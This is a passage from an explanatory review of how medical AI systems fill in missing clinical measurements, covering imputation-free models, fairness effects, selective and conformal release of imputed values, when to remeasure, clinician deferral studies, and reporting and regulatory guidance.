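The theorem assumes unlimited data, which hospitals never have. The 21 predictors in the Leuven study can be present or missing in up to 2.1 million combinations, but the study had only 241,501 daily records. No model could learn every pattern separately, so the theorem alone does not justify crude fills. But limited data also make it harder to train an elaborate imputer. In Le Morvan and Varoquaux's experiments, which used at most 50,000 training records, better fills helped only slightly. The benefit was greatest for simple neural networks without indicators, so a developer limited to a less flexible model has more reason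 to improve the imputation.

The objection is stronger when developers trained a model on complete records and can't retrain it, because the model has had no chance to adjust to filled values. Le Morvan and colleagues show that the resulting error can be large when the risk curve bends sharply and the missing value is very uncertain, the curved-risk problem described earlier. In that case, averaging the risk over an imputer's distribution can help.

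Clinicians may also read some filled values directly. Filling in every missing lactate as 2.0 can be harmless inside a prediction model but dangerous on a bedside screen. This direct use is the strongest reason for accurate imputation with well-calibrated error bars, because it doesn't depend on a gain in AUROC. It also requires different evidence, such as how often the error bars contain the true value and how large the errors are at dangerous values. Mamandipoor and colleagues suggest that hourly estimates could reduce unnecessary blood tests, but state that the estimates are not meant to replace tests a patient needs. They call for formal comparisons with measured values and trials in live care before anyone considers such a use.

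### Models that skip imputation

If imputing values adds so little, a developer may prefer a model that accepts missing values. Decision trees can do this easily. Suppose a tree divides patients by whether their lactate is above 2.5. During training, XGBoost tries sending the patients without a lactate result to each side and keeps the choice that gives the smaller prediction error. The tree can then use the fact that a result is missing, much as it would use a missingness indicator.

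In the 19-dataset benchmark, this built-in method worked best for XGBoost when half the values were missing and the model had no indicators. But a similar tree-based model did poorly in the 2021 simulations by Le Morvan and colleagues, possibly because trees approximate smooth curves in steps.

Skipping imputation also avoids a mismatch between how missing data are handled when a model is developed and when it is used. *Imputation Free Deep Survival Prediction with Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (Hong, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of QRISK3, a British calculator for the risk of heart disease and stroke. Its developers used multiple imputation that included the outcome, but the calculator fills gaps with averages for the patient's age and sex.

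One alternative is to fit a separate model to each pattern of gaps. This needs no assumption about why values are missing, but many patterns have few patients, and there is no model for patterns absent from training. Hong and colleagues address this with MissCVAE. One network compresses the mask into a short list of numbers, and another compresses the observed values into a second list, taking the compressed mask into account. A survival model then predicts the outcome from both lists. Because similar masks have similar lists, the model can apply what it learned from common patterns to rare ones.

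Hong and colleagues report that MissCVAE performed better than other methods on unseen patterns and when the pattern of gaps changed, both in simulations and in British general-practice records. They also warn that ordinary missing indicators can lead to overfitting when a record has many variables. But general-practice records differ greatly from hourly hospital data, so the advantage may not hold in intensive care.

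A model can also represent uncertainty without estimating any missing measurement. In *Uncertainty-Aware Foundation Models for Clinical Data*, Zhou, Zhang and Li (2026) convert each incomplete record into a distribution over possible patient states and average the predicted risk over draws from it. They train the model to produce compatible distributions from different parts of the same patient's record. They report better predictions and calibration, and describe the distribution's spread as epistemic uncertainty. But the network that produces the distribution has fixed weights, so, as with GP-VAE, the spread does not include uncertainty about the network.

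### Effects on different groups of patients

A choice of imputer that hardly changes the average AUROC can still affect some groups of patients more than others. Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, describe three ways in which gaps can differ between groups:

- **Access to care.** Patients who live far from a hospital or lack insurance may have fewer tests on record.
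- **Testing guidelines.** If guidelines rely on symptoms that are typical of men, such as chest pain in heart failure, women who mainly feel tired may not receive the next test.
- **Doctors' expectations.** A doctor may measure something only when expecting an abnormal result. General practitioners, for example, are more likely to record the weight of patients who are underweight or overweight.

A common approach is to fill each gap with the average of the patient's own group. Jeanselme and colleagues prove that this can make the filled-in values less accurate for the group it is meant to help. Suppose the recorded weights average 80 kg in the whole population and 90 kg in one group, where doctors mostly weigh heavy patients. If the group's unweighed patients actually average 75 kg, the group average is 15 kg too high for them, while the population average is only 5 kg too high. If they average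 92 kg, the group average is closer. The recorded data are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which average is fairer to use.

To study the effect on predictions, the researchers simulated 101,000 patients, of whom 1,000 belonged to a disadvantaged group. They removed half of one variable's values in the affected patients, filled the gaps in five ways and trained a simple regression model on each version. Over 100 repetitions, the five methods produced similar overall AUROCs. But when the gaps came from poor access to care, the disadvantaged group's AUROC differed by more than 0.1 depending on whether the gaps were filled with the population average or the group average. The group made up only 1% of patients, so this difference barely affected the overall AUROC.

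No method was fairest in every situation. Filling gaps with the group average gave the smallest difference in AUROC between the groups when access to care caused the gaps, and ordinary multiple imputation did so when guidelines caused them. When doctors' expectations caused the gaps, multiple imputation with group membership and missing indicators was best. But these indicators harmed the disadvantaged group when poor access was the cause, because a missing test then showed which group a patient belonged to and nothing about the patient's health.

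The simulation used an extreme imbalance and only two variables, so the difference of 0.1 is not an estimate for real hospitals. Jeanselme and colleagues report that the choice of imputation also changed the differences between groups in MIMIC-III, even among methods with similar overall performance. They recommend that developers try several imputation methods and report the results for each group, along with their assumptions about why values are missing. Disparities are hard to measure when groups are small. If a group has only 20 infections in the test set, moving one infected patient from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes the group's AUROC by 0.05. A hospital may therefore need several years of data, or data from other hospitals, to tell a real disparity from chance.

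## What to do with a filled value that may be wrong

Suppose an imputer fills a missing mean blood pressure with 67 mmHg and a standard deviation (SD) of 8.4, as in the earlier example. The hospital's software can use the 67 as is, pass the whole distribution to the risk model, leave the cell empty, ask staff to measure the pressure, or refer the case to a clinician. The best choice depends on whether the plausible pressures would lead to different decisions, and on how hard it would be to find out the actual pressure.

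### Using the value or its distribution

A filled value can have a large error and still be safe to use. In the earlier risk model, the alarm sounds at a risk of 12%, which corresponds to a pressure of 64.9 mmHg. If the estimate were 95 mmHg with the same SD of 8.4, the risk would be 0.7%. The true pressure would have to be at least 30 mmHg lower to set off the alarm, and the chance of that is about 1 in 6,000 under a normal distribution. This estimate is good enough for the alarm but might be too rough for setting a drug dose.

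If the estimate is 67, the plausible pressures lie on both sides of 64.9. The software then needs the distribution, because the risk averaged over those pressures triggers an alarm that the risk at 67 would not.

In *Impute With Confidence*, Weatherhead and Goldenberg suggest a simpler way to pass uncertainty on, by giving the downstream model each filled value's uncertainty as an extra input. They did not test the idea, and the similar weighting in V-RIN brought very little gain. The model would have to learn during training how much to discount an uncertain value, so a developer couldn't add the input to a model that is already trained.

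### Leaving uncertain gaps empty

In selective imputation, the software fills only the gaps whose estimated error is low enough. Weatherhead and Goldenberg tested this on 49,523 patients from MIMIC-IV, 113,381 from eICU and 12,859 from HiRID, using six vital signs from the first 24 hours of each stay. They proceeded as follows:

1. Hide 30% of the measured values and train an imputer, either SAITS or an ordinary Transformer, to fill them.
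2. Fill each gap 16 times with Monte Carlo dropout, and use the SD of the 16 results as the uncertainty.
3. Sort the hidden values of a separate group of validation patients by uncertainty, and note the cut-offs for the most certain 10%, 20% and so on.
4. In the real records, fill only the gaps whose uncertainty is below one of these cut-offs.
5. Train a decision-tree model to predict death from the partly filled records, and repeat for every cut-off, from filling nothing to filling everything.

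Values were hidden in five patterns. Three followed the standard missingness mechanisms (MCAR, MAR and MNAR). The other two removed all six vital signs together, one at scattered hours and the other in longer blocks.

The uncertainty was a good guide to the size of the errors. With both imputers and all five patterns, the mean absolute error generally rose as the cut-off admitted less certain values. For the Transformer on eICU with MAR gaps, the error changed by about 0.3 SDs across the range of cut-offs, or roughly 4 mmHg for a blood pressure with a population SD of 14.5 mmHg.

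The effect on predicting death was much less consistent. In one eICU setting, where the imputer had trained on long blocks, the AUPRC was higher when the software filled only the most certain 60% of gaps than when it filled more or fewer. In one HiRID setting, with SAITS trained on random gaps, the best cut-off was 20%. Many other settings had no clear optimum. Weatherhead and Goldenberg suggest that the clear cases may be those where the artificial gaps most resembled the real ones.

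Chance could also explain some of the peaks. Two imputers, five patterns and three databases give 30 combinations, each with 11 cut-offs, so a few curves would probably peak at a middle cut-off even if selection made no difference. The published AUPRC values also come from the validation patients, although half of all patients were set aside for testing. A developer who picks the best of 11 cut-offs and reports its score on the same patients will overstate the benefit.

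The percentages refer to the artificially hidden values. If real gaps last longer and are harder to fill, a cut-off that fills 60% of the hidden values may fill far fewer than 60% of the real gaps.

Selective imputation also requires a downstream model that can handle missing values. The decision-tree model can, and it also received indicators of which values were missing. For a patient with no earlier result, withholding an uncertain lactate from a score that defaults to normal values, such as VC-MAES, would have the same effect as filling in a normal lactate. A developer adding selective imputation to an existing model therefore has to check how the model handles missing values, and ideally retrain it on records with the same pattern of gaps.

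### Releasing values under an error limit

*SafeImpute* (He, Ai and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set a limit on the error in clinical units, which a cut-off such as "the most certain 60%" doesn't do. The system estimates HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over roughly the past three months, for patients with diabetes.

The user chooses a tolerance and a target false discovery rate. The tolerance is the smallest error that would be clinically unacceptable, such as one percentage point of HbA1c. The target false discovery rate is the largest acceptable share of released values with errors at least that large.

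The imputer represents each visit as a node in a graph. It links each visit to the same patient's previous and next visits, and to other patients' visits with similar laboratory results and trends. A neural network then passes information along these links to estimate the missing HbA1c.

To decide which estimates to release, the system gives each one a proxy risk score, which stands in for the unknown error:

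score = S + 0.1 × (1/√(*t* + 1) + 1/√(*v* + 1))

The system repeatedly deletes links at random, weak ones more often, and *S* is the standard deviation of the resulting estimates. *t* is the number of links to the patient's own visits, and *v* is the number of links to other patients' visits. Suppose two visits each have an *S* of 0.20. The first has two links to the patient's own visits and eight to other patients' visits, and its score is 0.29. The second has no links to the patient's own visits and one to another patient's visit, and its score is 0.37 because the estimate rests on less evidence.

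The score has no clinical meaning by itself, so the system compares it with scores from a calibration set, a group of *n* visits whose HbA1c is known. It finds the "bad" calibration estimates, whose errors reach the tolerance, and computes a conformal p-value for each new estimate:

p = (1 + number of bad calibration estimates with a lower score) / (*n* + 1)

Suppose the calibration set has 199 estimates, 80 of them bad, and three of the bad ones have scores below 0.29. The new estimate's p-value is then 4/200 = 0.02. A small p-value means that few bad estimates looked as safe as this one.

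Finally, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure decides how many estimates to release. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with its rank. For ten estimates and a target of 20%, the limit is the rank times 0.20/10:

| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

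If the other five p-values also exceed their limits, the third-ranked p-value is the last one within its limit, so the system releases the top three estimates and withholds the other seven.

A rough calculation shows why this controls the errors. The chance that an estimate is bad and still gets a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%, so the expected number of such errors among ten estimates is at most 0.5. If three values are released, the error share is at most about 17%, which is below the 20% target. The full proof, which He and colleagues take from earlier work by Jin and Candès, also accounts for the cut-off's dependence on the data. It requires the new estimates to be exchangeable with the calibration estimates, and it limits the error share only on average over repeated use.

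### How well the released values did

He and colleagues tested the system on records from the Mayo Clinic, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. They used a tolerance of 0.6 percentage points for the Mayo data and 1.0 for the other two.

| Dataset | Target error share | Estimates released | Errors among released estimates | Errors among all estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | 15% | 11.3% | 0% | about 38% |
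| MIMIC-III | 35% | 8.8% | 36.7% | about 43% |
| MIMIC-IV | 35% | 18.2% | 34.4% | about 45% |

The last column follows from other results reported by He and colleagues. On MIMIC-III, the system released 8.8% of the estimates and 63.3% of those were acceptable, so 5.6% of all estimates were both released and acceptable. They report that these were 9.8% of all acceptable estimates, so about 57% of all estimates were acceptable and about 43% were errors.

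Selection thus discarded more than nine in ten MIMIC-III estimates, but 36.7% of the released values were still wrong by a percentage point or more, compared with about 43% before selection. An error of that size could make a patient with an HbA1c of 8% appear to be at 7%, a common treatment target. The 36.7% is slightly above the 35% target for errors, but the guarantee is about averages, so a small excess in one experiment is compatible with it.

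The perfect result on the Mayo data appears to come from only six values. The dataset has 84 patients with an average of 7.4 visits each, and He and colleagues hid 10% of the measured HbA1c values for testing. They don't state the size of the test set, but the system released 11.32% of its estimates, which matches 6/53, and 18.18% of the acceptable ones, which matches 6/33. They tried 13 other imputers on the same released cases, and every success rate is a multiple of one sixth.

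Six correct values are weak evidence. Even if 39% of such estimates were wrong, all six would be right about 5% of the time. The cases also seem to have been easy, since the average of the training data was accurate enough for five of the six.

Spread alone may be a poor way to choose which values to release. When He and colleagues dropped the penalty for having few links and used only the spread, S, 63% of the values released on MIMIC-III were errors, which is worse than choosing at random. A likely reason is that an isolated visit has few links to delete, so its estimate hardly changes and looks reliable.

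This result also raises a question about the guarantee. Even with a poor score, the system should stay within its error limit by releasing fewer values. If the target was still 35%, either the system released very few values or one of the proof's conditions failed. For example, the proof assumes that no two scores are equal, but isolated visits could easily have identical values of S.

He and colleagues also chose the target for each dataset based on how many values the system would release, because it sometimes released almost none under strict targets. If they used the test data to make this choice, the guarantee does not strictly apply.

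The experiments also provide little evidence about tests that nobody ordered, because the MIMIC datasets contain only visits at which staff measured HbA1c, and the researchers hid 40% of those results at random. The calibration estimates would not be exchangeable with estimates for patients whose doctors saw no reason to test them. It is also unknown whether the released values improve predictions or treatment, which He and colleagues leave to future work.

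### When to measure again

Hossain and Milani describe "active imputation", in which an expert reviews the most uncertain values or staff collect new data, for example by repeating a blood-pressure reading. A new measurement takes time, so a hospital needs a way to decide when one is worthwhile.

Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 0.12 and a missed deterioration has a loss of 0.88, which matches the 12% threshold. For a patient with risk *r*, the expected loss with an alarm minus the expected loss without one is 0.12(1 − *r*) − 0.88*r* = 0.12 − *r*. The patient with an estimated pressure of 67 mmHg has an average risk of 12.4%, which is above the threshold, so the alarm should sound if nobody can measure the pressure.

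If staff measure the pressure first, the result may show that the alarm is unnecessary. Cancelling the alarm then saves 0.12 − *r*. If the measured pressure puts the risk above 12%, the alarm goes ahead and the measurement saves nothing.

| Measured pressure (mmHg) | Risk | Decision | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53.2 | 31% | Alarm | 0 |
| 61.3 | 16% | Alarm | 0 |
| 67.0 | 10% | No alarm | 0.02 |
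| 72.7 | 6% | No alarm | 0.06 |
| 80.8 | 3% | No alarm | 0.09 |

The value of measuring is the average saving over the imputer's whole distribution:

E[max(0, 0.12 − *r*)] ≈ 0.032

This is about a quarter of the harm from a false alarm. Staff should measure first if the burden of taking the reading, including any harm from the delay, is less than that. An arm-cuff reading takes about a minute and would usually be worth taking, but inserting a catheter into an artery just for this purpose probably would not be.

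If the average risk were below 12%, the default would be no alarm, and a measurement would help when it showed that the patient needed one. The value of the measurement would then be E[max(0, *r* − 0.12)].

The size of the uncertainty is a poor guide to which value to measure. The patient with an estimated pressure of 95 mmHg has the same SD of 8.4, but a new reading would almost never change the decision, so the benefit of taking one is close to zero. A hospital that sends staff to measure the most uncertain values first could waste their time on patients like this one.

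The calculation also needs an accurate SD. The earlier imputer that included only the uncertainty about its weights would not trigger the alarm, and would estimate the value of measuring at about 0.02 instead of 0.032. An overconfident imputer therefore makes both the alarm and the measurement that could correct the error less likely.

The example assumes that a new reading is accurate, is available immediately and can replace the missing one. Nobody can now measure a blood pressure from three hours ago, although a current reading may be more useful. A lactate result takes longer than a cuff reading, so for a patient who may be deteriorating, it can be safer to raise the alarm and order the test at the same time.

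### Referring the case to a clinician

A system can also withhold its output and leave the decision to a clinician. Studies of this approach often rely on simulations, which assume that clinicians then decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The AI gave diagnoses rather than filled-in measurements, so the study is only indirect evidence about imputation.

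The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause and chose treatments. Each clinician saw three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every AI prediction and 134 to a version that replaced unreliable predictions with the message "the model defers to you".

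The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. The system withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, so about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. A real system would not know which predictions were wrong, so it would select less accurately. The table shows the results for the conditions with withheld or mostly wrong predictions.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
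|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients without the condition who were treated for it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients with the condition who were not treated for it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Missed treatment rose from 31% to 42%, a statistically significant increase. Accuracy fell from 62% to 55%, but this drop was not statistically significant. A simulation that assumed clinicians would behave as if they had no AI would have predicted 62% accuracy.

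Jabbour and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Or they may have focused on the conditions for which the AI did give a prediction. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly more difficult when the system withheld predictions.

Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice, but by only two points among those who had. Training might therefore reduce the problem, but the study does not establish this, because the comparison was exploratory and the group that had used such a tool also included more physicians and older clinicians. Clinicians also always saw the cases without AI first, so fatigue or practice could have affected the comparison with that baseline.

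A withheld laboratory value could have a similar effect. If a screen shows filled-in values for heart rate and blood pressure but leaves lactate blank, a busy doctor may assume that lactate is not a concern. A message such as "lactate last measured five hours ago, consider repeating" would suggest a next step. This could plausibly help, since recommending a treatment seemed to work better than displaying a probability in the Utrecht nausea studies. A hospital would still need to test the wording with its own staff.

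### What reporting guidelines and regulators ask for

TRIPOD+AI is a reporting guideline for studies that develop or test clinical prediction models. Its item on missing data, as explained in the *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024), asks researchers to report:

- the number of missing values for each candidate predictor
- their assumptions about why values are missing
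- any patients or predictors they left out because of missing values, and why
- full details of the imputation method
- confirmation that they imputed the training and test data separately.

The last point is meant to prevent data leakage, which occurs when information from the test data influences the model. But "separately" could be misread as fitting a new imputer to the whole test set, which a hospital can't do for one patient at the bedside. Fitting the imputer on the training data and applying it unchanged to each test patient avoids leakage and matches clinical use.

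The item doesn't cover how accurate the filled values are or whether their stated uncertainty is calibrated, so a study can fully meet it without showing that an individual filled value is trustworthy.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the quality of such studies, with 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Both sets include a question on whether the analysis handled patients with missing data appropriately, and another on whether the predictors would be available when the model is used. Assessors should be able to use the second question to detect an imputer that fills in the lactate at hour 4 using a result from hour 5. The evaluation set also covers whether there is evidence that the researchers avoided data leakage. Assessors have to judge for themselves what counts as handling missing data appropriately.

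Published studies often do badly on these questions. *The role of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and prognosis*, a review of AI for brain scans after head injury, applied *PROBAST+AI* to ten prediction studies and rated the analysis in all ten as having a high risk of bias. The review lists poor handling of missing data among the reasons, along with overfitting and weak validation, but does not state how many studies had each problem.

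The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published nonbinding draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. The guidance recommends that manufacturers describe a device's inputs, including whether staff enter them by hand or the device receives them automatically, and any alert thresholds that users can change. A full description of the inputs would presumably have to explain what the device does when one is missing.

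The draft also warns about data drift, in which changes to the systems that supply a device's inputs affect its performance without users noticing. Drift could occur if a hospital started ordering lactate tests for every patient or if its laboratory analyser broke down. The trade news site MedTech Dive reports that the FDA plans to finalise the draft, and the FDA's list of planned guidance places it on the "B-list".

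### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer of a medical AI system that fills in missing values can ask:

1. **Missing data:** How often is each variable missing at the time step the model uses, and what evidence supports the developers' explanation?
2. **Timing:** Can the imputer fill one new patient's record using only data available at the moment of prediction?
3. **Realistic tests:** Do the artificial gaps resemble real ones in length, and do they affect the same variables together?
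4. **Calibration:** Do the stated intervals have the right coverage for the sickest patients as well as overall, and are they narrow enough to be useful?
5. **Simple alternatives:** Does the system predict better than a simple fill with missing indicators?
6. **Withheld values:** What share of values does the system release, how many of those are wrong, and what does the downstream model do with the blanks?
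7. **Remeasurement:** Does the system request a new measurement when the result could change the decision, or only when the uncertainty is large?
8. **Staff response:** Can staff tell filled values from measured ones, and have the developers tested what staff do when the system withholds a value?
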